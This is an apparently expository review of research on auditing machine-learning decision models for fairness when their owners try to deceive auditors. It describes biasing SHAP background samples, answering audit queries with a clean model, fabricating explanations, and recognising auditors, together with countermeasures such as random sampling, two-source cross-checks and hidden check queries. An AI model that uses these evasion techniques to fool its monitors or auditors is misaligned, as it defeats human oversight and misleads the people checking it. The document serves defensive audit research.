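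The ideal-case arithmetic above suggests that the owner of a model with a switch can lower its score only by hiding less or by making the harmless model less harmless. That argument does not cover models without a switch, so even when a model passes CAD-Detect, an auditor still has to check by other means how it treats real people.

### An honest model with a hand-picked background

The checks so far depend on KernelSHAP's background set being a fair sample of the real records. In *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) studied an owner who biases that sample without changing the model. The interface gives everyone the same answers, so CAD-Detect would find no switch in behavior.

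In their scenario, the auditor first asks for the model's scores for every person in the owner's data, sorted by a sensitive feature such as gender. Women do worse. The owner replies that the model does not use gender and that the difference comes from acceptable features. This can be true. Laberge and colleagues simulate a job that requires heavy lifting, in which past hiring depended only on height and muscle mass, and 73 per cent of the men but 11 per cent of the women got the job.

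To check the owner's claim, the auditor uses SHAP to divide the difference among the features. It compares women, the foreground $\mathcal F$, with men, the background $\mathcal B$, and averages the attributions over many pairs of one woman $x$ and one man $z$:

$$\Phi_i=\underset{x\sim\mathcal F,\;z\sim\mathcal B}{E}\bigl[\phi_i(f,x,z)\bigr],\qquad \sum_i\Phi_i=\underset{x\sim\mathcal F}{E}[f(x)]-\underset{z\sim\mathcal B}{E}[f(z)].$$

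The attributions add up to the gap in average scores between men and women. Because the full records are private, both sides agree that the owner will hand over only a few hundred rows from each group. Small samples are common anyway, since explainers in the standard SHAP software randomly cut any background dataset of more than 100 rows down to 100. The owner draws the women at random but picks the men to make gender seem unimportant.

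A small example shows why the choice matters. Suppose a lender's model gives a score of 1 to every man and to every woman with high savings, and 0.6 to every woman with low savings. Half of the men and half of the women have low savings, so women score 0.2 lower than men on average.

| Men in the background set | Attribution of gender | Attribution of savings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | −0.20 | 0.00 | −0.20 |
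| Only men with high savings | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.20 |

When SHAP compares a woman with low savings to a man with low savings, only gender differs, so gender receives the whole loss of 0.4. When it compares her to a man with high savings, the loss appears only if both features change, so they share it equally. The owner halves gender's attribution by supplying only men with high savings for comparison, which moves the other half to savings, a feature that a bank can defend.

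The trick works only if gender affects some applicants' scores more than others. If the model took the same amount off every woman's score, gender would receive the same attribution whichever men the owner picked for the background. The owner also cannot reduce the total attribution, because the auditor already knows the gap from the full list of scores. Any attribution the owner removes from gender has to reappear on other features, and the auditor can ask about those.

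### Tests that see only the scores

The auditor in this scenario knows that the owner might have picked the rows. The only complete information the auditor has is the list of scores, so it checks by comparing the scores of the supplied rows with those of everyone in the same group. Laberge and colleagues use two standard tests for this.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the whole distribution. The auditor draws its own random sample $S$ of scores from the full list and measures the largest vertical distance between its cumulative curve and the curve for the owner's sample $S'$:

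$$\mathrm{KS}(S,S')=\sup_{t}\,\bigl|\hat F_S(t)-\hat F_{S'}(t)\bigr|.$$

The Wald test compares averages. If the $M$ supplied rows have a mean score of $\bar y$, and the full group has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the auditor computes

$$W=\frac{\bar y-\mu}{\sigma/\sqrt{M}},$$

which approximately follows a standard bell curve if the rows are a random sample. With two tests for each of two groups, the auditor runs four tests in all. It divides the 5 per cent significance level by four and flags the owner if any test falls below 1.25 per cent.

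With 200 rows and a standard deviation of 0.3, the Wald test rejects only when the average score is off by more than about 0.05. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs the two curves to differ by about 0.16 at some point. The auditor already has the scores of the whole group, so it could make this second test more sensitive by comparing the owner's rows with all of them instead of with another 200. In a large group, that would lower the required difference to about 0.11.

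Laberge and colleagues confirmed that the tests rarely flag an honest owner. They drew fair random samples 1,000 times for each combination of dataset and model type, and the tests flagged between 3.8 and 5.0 per cent of them, in line with the 5 per cent target. These rates do not measure how often the tests catch a dishonest owner.

They then ran 46 attacks on models for COMPAS, US census incomes, bank marketing, and Communities and Crime, with 200 supplied rows from each group. The sensitive feature's attribution fell by a median of about 90 per cent on COMPAS and bank marketing, and by about 50 per cent on the other two. The tests consistently failed to detect the selection.

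That failure was partly due to the experiment's design. The simulated owner knew the auditor's tests, tried them on its own samples, and accepted only a way of choosing rows that the tests flagged less than 10 per cent of the time. Since the tests also flag an honest owner about 5 per cent of the time, this dishonest owner is at most about twice as likely to set off an alarm as an honest one. The experiment measures how much an owner can hide within that limit, which is nearly everything on two of the datasets.

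Cruder tampering worked less well. An earlier method altered the background records instead of selecting among them, which created unrealistic rows. The auditor soon caught it on the two datasets with the most features, bank marketing and Communities and Crime. On the census data it often escaped detection, but it reduced the sensitive feature's attribution by at most about 15 per cent after two and a half hours of computing. Redrawing random samples until one looked favourable also achieved less, because averages over 200 rows vary little by chance.

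The method applies to SHAP tools that break the links between features, as most do, and Laberge and colleagues did not adapt it to versions that preserve them. It targets one sensitive feature at a time. In preliminary runs on the census data, they tried to hide gender together with marital status and relationship, which can reveal a person's gender. They shrank the attributions of two of the three, while the third stayed about the same or grew slightly. An auditor who examines the related features as a group therefore makes the owner's task harder.

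An auditor who runs the standard SHAP software on the supplied rows gets the same misleading attributions that the owner reported, so repeating the calculation offers no protection. The tests miss the selection because they compare only the model's outputs. In the savings example, every man has a score of 1, so the outputs for men with high savings are the same as those for a random sample of men. An auditor who compared savings instead would see at once that none of the 200 rows drawn from the group has low savings, although half the men in the group do.

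### Letting the auditor draw the rows

Checking inputs as well as outputs requires access to more data. Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, tested how much this helps when a supervisory authority can see the owner's full dataset. In their setup, the owner wants to improve the disparate impact ratio, a simpler figure than an attribution. The ratio is the acceptance rate of the group accepted less often divided by that of the group accepted more often, and rules often require it to be at least 0.8. The owner submits a sample of 10 or 20 per cent of its data, and the authority compares the sample with the full data using seven statistical tests, some of which include the input features.

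The table shows the best ratio a sample reached without any of the seven tests flagging it. Lafargue and colleagues assume the owner knows the tests, which they consider a reasonable legal assumption.

| Dataset | True ratio | Best undetected ratio, 10% sample | Best undetected ratio, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census income) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
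| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Public coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | no improvement |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

On four of the seven datasets, the owner could not raise the ratio close to 0.8. Larger samples left it less room to do so on every dataset, and Lafargue and colleagues call sample size the auditor's most effective lever. Combining tests also helped, because samples that stayed close to the full data by one measure of distance looked different by another. On the other three datasets, the owner still reached 0.8 with a fifth of its data. Two of those started with ratios near 0.7. In the fraud data, only about 1 per cent of records are positive cases, so a few changes can move the ratio. These results do not show how far an owner could change a SHAP attribution while passing the same seven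 tests.

Lafargue and colleagues recommend that auditors avoid letting the owner choose the sample freely. In the scenario of Laberge and colleagues, the auditor could draw the rows without seeing any more private data than before:

1. The owner gives each record a number and sends the auditor the scores, the sensitive feature, and a digital fingerprint of each full record. The fingerprint is a code that changes if anyone alters the record but does not reveal its contents.
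2. The auditor draws 200 record numbers at random from each group.
3. The owner hands over only those records, and the auditor checks them against the fingerprints.
4. The auditor sends the records to the model, confirms that the scores match the list, and runs SHAP with these rows.

The fingerprints stop the owner from swapping a chosen record for a more convenient one with the same score. Checking scores alone would not prevent this, since all the men in the savings example have identical scores. The owner may still claim that some chosen records are missing or too sensitive to share. Each exception gives the owner back some control over the selection, so the auditor should report how many there were and check whether their scores differ from the rest.

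## What if the owner serves a clean model to the whole audit?

CAD-Detect catches a scaffolded model only because the auditor's real records still go to the biased model. But an owner who knows which queries come from the auditor can send all of them, including the real records, to the harmless model.

In the lender example, every answer the auditor receives would then follow the loan share, for copies and real records alike, so CAD-Detect would find no more than it would for an honest lender. Explanations built from far copies and near copies would both rank the loan share first. If women ask for loans of the same size as men do, the auditor would also find no gender gap in refusals. The owner no longer needs a detector, because customers reach the biased model through the ordinary service and the auditor reaches the harmless one through the audit interface. It therefore avoids the trade-off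 between hiding the bias and keeping it.

Owners can often recognise an auditor easily. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, point out that auditors usually declare their audits and that owners can easily detect undeclared ones. According to *TikTok's Research API* (2025), TikTok can monitor all the work that non-academic researchers do in the environment it offers them, and its employees check larger queries by hand before the researchers get the results.

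### The bouncer's excuse

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares a company that explains its own decisions to a club bouncer. A bouncer who turns people away for their skin colour will hide this and invent a reason they are likely to accept. In this setting, the company's decision is real and only the explanation is false. The company produces the false explanation in three steps.

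1. It decides the case with its biased model.
2. It builds a harmless model that ignores the sensitive features but gives the same decision for this one person.
3. It explains the harmless model's decision and sends that explanation to the person.

A single explanation can never expose this, because some harmless model always gives the same decision for that applicant. If the company refused the applicant, the simplest such model refuses them and accepts everyone else. That rule would look odd as an explanation, but there are many others. Reversing the answers of any harmless yes-or-no rule gives another harmless rule, so exactly half of all harmless rules agree with the company's decision on any given person. For decision trees, Le Merrer and Trédan give a short procedure that removes every question about a sensitive feature and keeps the branch the applicant would have followed.

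Several people comparing their results can detect a false explanation more easily than one person can. If a bouncer turns one person away for wearing white shoes and then admits someone else in white shoes, the reason he gave was false. Le Merrer and Trédan call two inputs an incoherent pair if they have the same values on every acceptable feature but receive different decisions. They prove that such a pair exists if and only if the decisions depend on a sensitive feature. But finding one may require searching every possible input, and an incomplete search that finds none does not show that the company's explanations are true.

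They estimated the difficulty on the German Credit data. They trained 30 small neural networks and treated employment, sex and marital status, age, and foreign nationality as the sensitive features. They then gave each of 50 applicants the sensitive values of the 49 others and counted how often the decision changed.

| Features swapped | Swaps that changed the decision | Pairs needed for 99% confidence, as published | Pairs needed, recalculated |
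|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.86% | 490 | 246 |
| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | 2,555 | 1,704 |
| Age | 1.40% | 368 | 327 |
| Foreign nationality | 2.27% | 301 | 201 |
| All four | 4.25% | 160 | 107 |

The last column uses the standard formula $1-(1-p)^n$ for the chance of at least one incoherent pair in $n$ independent tries. The published counts fit the same formula at 99.9 per cent confidence, if the paper swapped its figures for employment and age. The test therefore needs somewhat fewer tries than the paper suggests. When the experimenters set a randomly chosen sensitive feature to a random value, 8.09 per cent of the changes altered the decision, but a company could spot such artificial profiles more easily.

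These percentages are low partly because nobody had trained the networks to discriminate. For a lender that decides by gender alone, the first pair of applications differing only in gender would reveal the rule. The harder problem is that the pair test depends on real decisions. If the harmless model answers the auditor, both applications in every pair get the same answer, so the test finds nothing. Le Merrer and Trédan add that a company can obstruct the search by limiting queries, which many online services already do for security.

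### Models that can fit any answers

An auditor might hope to hold the owner to the answers it gave during the audit. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies an owner that answers truthfully during the audit and may replace the model afterwards. The new model has to repeat every answer the auditor has seen, or a second round of the same queries would expose the change. The auditor knows the type of model, such as a decision tree of a certain depth, and measures the gap between two groups' acceptance rates.

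The question is how far the gap could move after the audit. If the type of model is flexible enough to fit any set of answers, the width of the possible range is

$$2-(s_1+s_0),$$

where $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the shares of each group that the auditor queried. Suppose a lender has 5,000 potential applicants of each gender and the auditor queries 500 of each. The range is then 1.8, out of a maximum of 2. The lender has committed itself on a tenth of the women and a tenth of the men, and may treat the rest however it likes. The formula contains only the number of people queried in each group, so no clever choice of queries can beat random sampling.

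Godinot and colleagues also tested less flexible models. In one simulation with 1,000 possible inputs, the model was a list that could store 500 answers. Even the best choice of 300 queries barely brought the range down to 1. They then compared linear models, perceptrons, decision trees and boosted trees on COMPAS, census incomes and student grades, using 500 combinations of settings and auditing 10 per cent of each dataset. The range was wider for models that could fit arbitrary answers more easily, and it came close to 2 on the income and grade data.

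On COMPAS and the census incomes, the models that predicted best on new data were fairly rigid, with a range near 0, so a lender that chose its model honestly would be easy to audit. But a dishonest lender could choose a flexible model and lose little accuracy. The loss was below 1 percentage point for every type of model and dataset, except for trees and linear models on the student grades, the smallest dataset.

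Even without a flexible learning algorithm, an owner can store the auditor's queries with the answers it gave and run any model it likes on everyone else. If the auditor repeated the audit, every answer would be unchanged. Serving a clean model to the whole audit gives the owner even more freedom, because the original answers need not have come from the model real users get. Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators need either more than the ability to send queries or certificates that the company must compute and the regulator can check with little computation.

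### Comparing the audit interface with the public service

The owner controls what the auditor sees at the audit interface, but it also has to serve its customers. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023, revised 2026) builds a test, the Two-Source Audit Model, on this constraint. One source is the audit interface, and the other is a record of the model's behaviour obtained outside that interface, most obviously from the website or app that customers use.

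The paper proves that the audit interface alone can never be enough to detect this. If a fair model exists whose answers would pass the audit, an owner can return those answers, and the auditor cannot distinguish them from the answers of a company that really runs the fair model.

1. The auditor sends queries to the audit interface and computes the disparate impact ratio. The model fails the fairness test if the ratio is below 0.8, a long-standing rule of thumb in US employment law.
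2. The auditor collects some decisions from the public service.
3. It matches each of these with the corresponding query at the audit interface and counts the mismatches.
4. If there are more mismatches than ordinary error can explain, the auditor concludes that the owner has manipulated the audit interface.

The two verdicts are separate because a company can run an unfair model openly or conceal it, and the two cases call for different legal responses.

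Matching is imperfect because the two sources rarely record the same things. An audit interface for a hiring tool might have a field for gender, while the public form accepts only a CV, so the auditor has to guess gender from the applicant's first name. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues classified French names ending in a, e or i as female, those ending in h or y as either, and the rest as male. This rule was right 94.2 per cent of the time, but they tested it on just twenty names, the ten most popular for girls and for boys in France in 2024. An auditor should expect more errors in a real population, since the rule would classify Pierre and Philippe as female.

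### How many answers the owner has to falsify

Suppose the owner hides a bias against women by turning a share $\gamma$ of their refusals into acceptances at the audit interface. The ratio the auditor sees is then

$$\mu_{\text{audit}}=\mu_{\text{true}}(1-\gamma)+\frac{\gamma}{Y},$$

where $\mu_{\text{true}}$ is the ratio at the public service and $Y$ is the share of men whom the model accepts. Take a lender that accepts 50 of 100 men and 12 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.24. It refuses 88 women. If it turns 32 per cent of those refusals into acceptances, 28 more women appear to get a loan, and the auditor counts 40. The formula gives $0.24\times0.68+0.32/0.5=0.80$, just enough to pass.

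The true ratio of 0.24 and the manipulation rate of 32 per cent come from the main experiment, a simulated audit of a model that predicts incomes in US census data. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues do not state $Y$, but they report a ratio of 0.83 at that rate, which implies a $Y$ of about 0.48. The share of refusals the lender must falsify depends heavily on $Y$. If the lender accepted only 30 per cent of men and the true ratio stayed the same, falsifying 18 per cent of the refusals would be enough.

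The paper also gives a general formula for the rate at which an auditor with one source becomes blind:

$$\gamma_0=\frac{z_\alpha\,\sigma}{\sqrt{N_{\text{audit}}}\,\bigl(\tau-1/Y\bigr)},$$

where $\tau$ is the legal threshold of 0.8 and the remaining terms are the margin of error of the audit. Since $Y$ is a share, $1/Y$ is at least 1, so the denominator is negative and the formula yields a negative rate of lying. The derivation assumes an owner whose true ratio is already at the threshold, and such an owner has no need to lie. An auditor with an estimate of the true ratio should instead solve the earlier relation for $\gamma$, which gives $(\tau-\mu_{\text{true}})/(1/Y-\mu_{\text{true}})$. For the lender, this is 0.56 / 1.76, or 0.32.

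### The test on mismatches

If the owner is honest, mismatches come only from errors in the matching. With $N$ cross-checks and an error rate $q$, the number of mismatches follows a binomial distribution. At an error rate of 5.8 per cent, 127 cross-checks produce about 7 mismatches on average. The rule in the paper sets the threshold at 12. The auditor should flag the owner only above that number, which would happen to an honest owner about 3 per cent of the time. The protocol as written also flags a count of exactly 12, which raises the false alarm rate to nearly 7 per cent, above its 5 per cent target.

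If the owner falsifies a share $\gamma$ of the answers, the mismatch rate rises to

$$q_\gamma=\gamma(1-q)+(1-\gamma)q.$$

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues report that 127 cross-checks, out of a budget of 750 queries, detected the manipulation 70 per cent of the time, a figure they say they calculated from the binomial formula. But with $\gamma$ at 0.32 the mismatch rate is 34 per cent, so the auditor should expect about 43 mismatches. The chance of seeing 12 or fewer is less than one in a million, which would make detection practically certain. A 70 per cent detection rate corresponds to a $\gamma$ of about 0.06.

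Part of the difference may come from who is in the sample. The formula is right if all 127 cross-checks concern women whom the public service refused, since only their answers change. If the cross-checks instead cover everybody, a third of whom are women, and the model refuses 88 per cent of those women, then the owner has falsified only about 9 per cent of the answers. Detection then falls to about 92 per cent, still well above 70 per cent.

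Other details are inconsistent too. The printed definition of $\gamma$ counts acceptances that turn into refusals, but the owner turns refusals into acceptances. One budget assigns 90 per cent of 750 queries to cross-checks, which would be 675, but the reported number is around 340. The results for four ways of falsifying the answers are also puzzling.

| How the owner changes the answers for women | Level of manipulation | Ratio the auditor sees | Detected |
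|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts a share of the refused women | 32% | 0.83 | 70% |
| Raises every woman's score | 54% | 0.82 | 57% |
| Accepts the refused women with the highest scores | 30% | 0.82 | 37% |
| Accepts each refused woman with a fixed probability | 36% | 0.81 | 80% |

The first and last rows describe what amounts to the same procedure. The ratio depends only on how many women the owner accepts, and each additional woman raises it by the same amount. All four owners therefore had to falsify nearly the same number of answers to show nearly the same ratio, and the binomial test should have caught them about equally often. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues instead attribute the low detection rate in the third row to that owner needing fewer false answers.

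The reported detection rates are therefore unreliable, though correcting the arithmetic makes the test look stronger. The basic logic also holds on COMPAS. The production model there almost never gave the favourable result to the disadvantaged group, so the owner had to falsify many answers to pass, and the test caught the falsification almost every time, however the auditor divided the budget.

The auditor needs to know the matching error in advance, and must not get it from the owner. Suppose the lender claimed that its records match only 66 per cent of the time, perhaps because applicants often retype their details. The threshold for 127 cross-checks would rise from 12 to about 52, and the 43 mismatches would fall below it. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that an owner who influences the error estimate can always defeat the test. They recommend calibrating on outside sources, such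 as a census, and compare this rule to the requirement that financial auditors be independent.

### Labelled data that the owner has not seen

Some auditors cannot reach the public service but have private records with known correct answers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, ICML 2025) uses such records as the second source. For the lender, they could describe another bank's past borrowers and whether each one repaid. The auditor sends the records to the audit interface and checks whether the acceptance rates are equal and whether the answers are accurate enough to come from a serious model.

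A clean model whose answers differ from the real model's for many people should make more mistakes than the real one. An owner that knows the records can avoid this by choosing answers that are both fair and accurate enough. The auditor therefore gains nothing from a public dataset, or from any other knowledge that the owner also has.

Privacy does not guarantee detection either. If the correct answers show no gap between the groups, the test has no power, because a model can then be both perfectly fair and perfectly accurate. The test works best where true outcomes differ between groups. Even there, an honest company that voluntarily equalised its acceptance rates would lose accuracy in the same way as one that did so only for the audit, so the auditor could not tell them apart by that loss.

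Garcia Bourrée and colleagues measured how large a gap between groups an owner could hide before its answers became too inaccurate. They tested for gaps by race in Minnesota employment records and by gender in photographs of celebrities. The simulated owner adapted four standard methods for making models fairer and applied them only to the auditor's queries. It could hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points, which was the entire gap in nearly all cases.

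Increasing the audit from 100 to 5,000 records eliminated the hidden gap in only one of the four cases, a model that decides whether a person in a photograph is smiling. People rarely disagree about a smile, so good models make few errors and the auditor can set a strict limit on them. Predicting whether somebody has a job is harder. Even the best models are wrong about many people, so an owner can change the answers for doubtful cases without looking unusually inaccurate. Predicting repayment is more like predicting employment than recognizing a smile.

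The theory behind the test assumes that an honest model always stays within the auditor's limit on errors, which rules out false alarms by definition. This assumption can easily fail in practice. In the experiments, the limit was the error rate of the best model the researchers had trained. A small bank with an ordinary model would exceed that limit without lying, so an auditor would have to relax it, which would give dishonest owners more room to cheat.

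### Check queries hidden in the audit

Instead of judging accuracy, the auditor can mix in queries to which it already knows the model's real answer, for instance because it asked the public service earlier. Any different answer at the audit interface then reveals a lie. In their 2026 paper, Godinot and colleagues calculate how well this works. Let the owner falsify $m$ of the $n$ answers, and let the auditor include $k$ check queries, each of which escapes the owner's notice with probability $r$. The chance that at least one of them exposes the owner is

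$$1-\left(1-\frac{r\,m}{n}\right)^{k}.$$

An owner that changes only a few answers is hard to catch. In an audit of 200 men and 200 women, an owner whose model exceeds the permitted gap by 1 percentage point has to change only two answers. With 20 check queries that the owner cannot recognise, the auditor would catch it about 10 per cent of the time. If the model exceeds the gap by 20 points, the owner has to change 40 answers, and the same 20 queries would catch it 88 per cent of the time.

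Godinot and colleagues therefore propose forcing a dishonest owner to falsify more answers. The owner answers for a large set of candidate records, and the auditor retrieves the answers for a small secret subset using private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique for reading database entries without revealing which ones. Because the owner cannot tell which answers the auditor will check, a dishonest one has to falsify answers throughout the candidate set to be sure of passing. One version of the technique also lets the auditor confirm that the owner did not change its answers partway through.

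This protects the choice of records but does not hide the audit, so an owner can still label the entire candidate set with a clean model. Only a second source can show that customers get a different model.

### When two interfaces differ for ordinary reasons

Researchers have repeatedly found that the data a company supplies for research differ from what its users see. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac (2026) reconstructed the feeds of two test accounts on TikTok and Meta's platforms during two election periods, looked up the same posts through the companies' official research interfaces, and concluded that the interfaces fall short of supporting independent audits. In the TikTok project mentioned above, researchers tested the company's research interface with videos they had come across themselves, and they state explicitly that they make no accusation.

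Meta's case shows how hard it is to infer a motive. Researchers found errors in the data that Meta had shared with academics through Social Science One, and Facebook's ranking algorithm changed during a 2020 study of political polarisation. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite discrepancies at TikTok and Meta as evidence that manipulation of audit interfaces is not merely theoretical. The discrepancies show that a second source can reveal problems that a single interface would hide, but not that either company meant to deceive anyone, since software faults, missing data and routine updates can produce the same pattern.

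A 2025 Reuters report that Godinot and colleagues recount gives stronger evidence of intent. Japanese regulators searched Meta's public library of advertisements for scams. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that the regulators used, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the scam advertisements that came up, without checking its advertisements systematically. This made the platform look cleaner than it was.

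*Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) assumes that developers will avoid falsifying outputs because the penalties could be severe, and will prefer manipulation that they can describe in vague terms, such as "post-processing". In the Reuters account, Meta did not need to falsify search results, because it had altered the library's contents where the regulators were looking. A penalty for lying to an auditor might therefore not have deterred it.

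Differences also arise where nobody has alleged deception. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini gave to identical questions sent through the chat page and through the programming interface, or API, that developers use. The study covered seven systems and nine benchmarks and repeated each question five times, with paired queries sent within seconds of each other. The systems scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API, with gaps of 1.9 to 4.6 points for individual systems. Answers through the API were also more consistent, and repeated runs agreed 96.9 per cent of the time, against 94.8 per cent on the chat page.

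Wang and colleagues tried to close the accuracy gap by adjusting the API's settings. For the five models whose hidden instructions had circulated publicly, adding those instructions reduced the average absolute difference from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the randomness of the answers had no significant effect. They could not confirm that the API and the chat page ran the same version of each model, so different versions may explain part of the gap.

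An auditor who uses two sources has to allow for differences like these. If an honest lender's interfaces disagreed on 3.4 per cent of records for ordinary reasons, and the auditor allowed only for the 5.8 per cent matching error, a test with 127 cross-checks would wrongly flag the lender about one time in three. The auditor can estimate this ordinary disagreement by comparing the two interfaces of companies that have no reason to hide anything, but those companies may have built their systems quite differently.

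### An owner who recognises the auditor at the public service

The Two-Source Audit Model assumes that the owner does not single out the auditor at the public service. If the owner does, the clean model answers there too, the two sources agree, and the test misses the manipulation. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suggest changing IP addresses and imitating ordinary users to make the auditor harder to recognise.

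The owner may need to recognise only some of the auditor's visits. In the example with 127 cross-checks spread over men and women, recognising a third of the visits would lower the detection rate from about 92 to 70 per cent. If the auditor directed all the cross-checks at women whom the public service had refused, the owner would have to recognise about four in five visits to achieve the same result.

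Posing as an ordinary user is difficult in practice. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours, partly to avoid triggering the systems that detect automated users, and they warn that terms of service may forbid this kind of testing. Posing as a loan applicant is harder still, because lenders check identities and credit histories, and an invented applicant would fail those checks before the model made any decision.

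The auditor could avoid this problem by using decisions the lender made for real customers. If enough people shared their applications and the lender's replies, the auditor could send the same applications to the audit interface and count the mismatches. The lender would have made the original decisions before it knew that anyone would compare them. It could still recognise the applications and repeat its original answers, but the auditor would then see the biased decisions that the lender meant to hide.

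## How much access does an auditor need?

Comparing the audit interface with customers' own records can reveal that an owner is showing auditors a cleaner model than customers get, but many auditors cannot collect enough of those records. They can instead ask the owner for the scores behind the model's decisions, its internal states or the model itself. Owners often refuse because this material can help competitors copy the model and may reveal personal data. Some kinds of access make deception much harder, but an owner can grant others and still show the auditor the wrong model.

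### What each level of access adds

An auditor with black-box access sees only the model's outputs, while one with white-box access also sees its inner workings. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) uses the term "outside-the-box access" for access to information about how the owner built and deployed the model, such as its code, documentation and data.

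| What the auditor sees | What it makes possible | How an owner can still deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | CAD-Detect, explanations, refusal counts, pairs that differ in one feature | Answer the audit with a clean model |
| Scores | Sharper explanations, checks for unusual confidence | Return false answers with ordinary confidence |
| Hidden layers | Checks that the internal state fits the input | Return the internal states of a clean model |
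| Weights and code | Unlimited private queries, a search for the switch itself | Hand over a model that customers never meet |
| Decision logs | Surrogates, counts by group, replays of real cases | Edit or withhold records |

Scores help most with applicants who are far from the lender's cut-off. Such an applicant may get the same decision on every altered copy, which leaves LIME no variation to fit, but the score would still change a little from copy to copy.

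With the weights and the code, an auditor can run the model on its own computer. The owner then cannot limit the queries, search them for clusters of similar applications, or recognise the auditor's account. A scaffolded model would still deceive LIME, because its detector uses only the input. The code might contain a visible branch that sends some inputs to one model and the rest to another. But an owner could train a single network to imitate the biased model on real records and the harmless one on LIME's altered copies. The code would then look like that of an ordinary network, and the auditor would have to detect the switch from the network's answers, for instance with CAD-Detect.

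Decision logs are the only item in the table that describes what happened to real applicants, and white-box access doesn't necessarily include them. It usually doesn't include the training data either, as Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. They argue that every audit should have at least black-box access, partly because black-box results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. Scaffolded models break that guarantee for altered copies, and an owner who serves a clean model for the whole audit breaks it for every query.

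### An experiment with 1,500 models

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho measured how much each level of access helps an auditor catch false answers. They trained 1,500 small neural networks to make yes-or-no decisions, each on its own artificial dataset with five features. Each network had three hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 units.

In one scenario, the auditor asks about one input and a dishonest owner returns the model's response to a different one. Suppose a lender refuses a woman's application and the auditor submits it to the model. The lender looks for a similar applicant whom the model accepts with about the same confidence, and returns everything the model produced for that person.

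Goyal, Cen and Ho built and tested a probe for auditors, a small neural network that reads a query and its response and estimates how likely the response is to be false.

1. They set aside about 1,050 of the models for training and 240 for the final test, and used the remainder to tune the probe.
2. They drew a shared pool of 2,000 inputs and divided it in the same proportions, so that the test used new inputs as well as new models.
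3. For each query they produced one honest response and one false one, always with the opposite decision.
4. They trained probes that saw only the decision, then added the score and the three hidden layers one at a time, starting from the output.
5. They varied the number of queries per training model from 1 to 1,400 and the size of the probe from 500 to 100,000 parameters.

They graded the probes by AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the probe finds a randomly chosen false response more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, counting ties as half:

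$$\text{AUROC}=P(s_{\text{false}}>s_{\text{honest}})+\tfrac12\,P(s_{\text{false}}=s_{\text{honest}}),$$

where $s$ is the suspicion score. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect probe reaches 1. A hundred false and a hundred honest responses form 10,000 pairs, and a probe with an AUROC of 0.69 orders about 6,900 of them correctly.

| Auditor sees | Average gain in AUROC | Running total (sum of the gains) |
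|---|---|---|
| Decision only | – | 0.50 |
| + score | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| + last hidden layer | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| + middle hidden layer | almost none | 0.64 |
| + first hidden layer | 0.05 | 0.69 |

With decisions alone, the probe did no better than chance, however many queries or parameters it had. Each artificial dataset had its own random rule, so a "yes" was no evidence of whether the model would really say yes to that input. Goyal, Cen and Ho note that the probe would have had to learn the audited model itself. Real lenders are more alike. Nearly all refuse an applicant with no income and large debts, so a probe trained on lending models might get some signal from decisions alone.

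The first hidden layer probably helps because it is closest to the input and keeps details that later layers discard. Results improved with more queries up to about 100 per model, with little gain after that. Larger probes rarely helped.

The averages in the table cover all the data and probe sizes, including probes trained on a single query per model, so a well-equipped auditor would do better than 0.69. Even so, one response would be weak evidence. For example, if one response in twenty is false and the suspicion scores for honest and false responses follow bell curves of equal width, an auditor with an AUROC of 0.69 who flags a tenth of the honest responses would catch about 28 per cent of the false ones. Only about one accusation in eight would be right.

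Scores help an auditor more when the owner is careless. In a variant of the experiment, the owner swapped in the nearest input that had the opposite decision, without trying to match the model's confidence. Such inputs lie close to the cut-off, which is zero on the score scale, so their scores were suspiciously near zero and scores alone gave almost perfect detection. An auditor should ask for scores even though they add only 0.08 against a careful owner.

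### Fairness needs data more than access

The same study included a task with no deception, in which the probe estimated the gap in acceptance rates between two groups. The researchers used 1,650 small networks for this task, training some to widen the gap and others to narrow it. The probe received between 4 and 100 queries at once, half from each group, and its error was the average distance between its estimate and the true gap.

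More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, at least for probes with 10,000 parameters or more. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

A gap is the difference between two averages of the model's decisions, so an auditor can estimate it from the decisions alone. Access to the model's hidden layers does not make up for having too few people in the sample. If a lender accepts about half of each group, an estimate of the gap from two men and two women has a standard error of 0.5. With 50 of each, the standard error is 0.1, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 5,000 of each.

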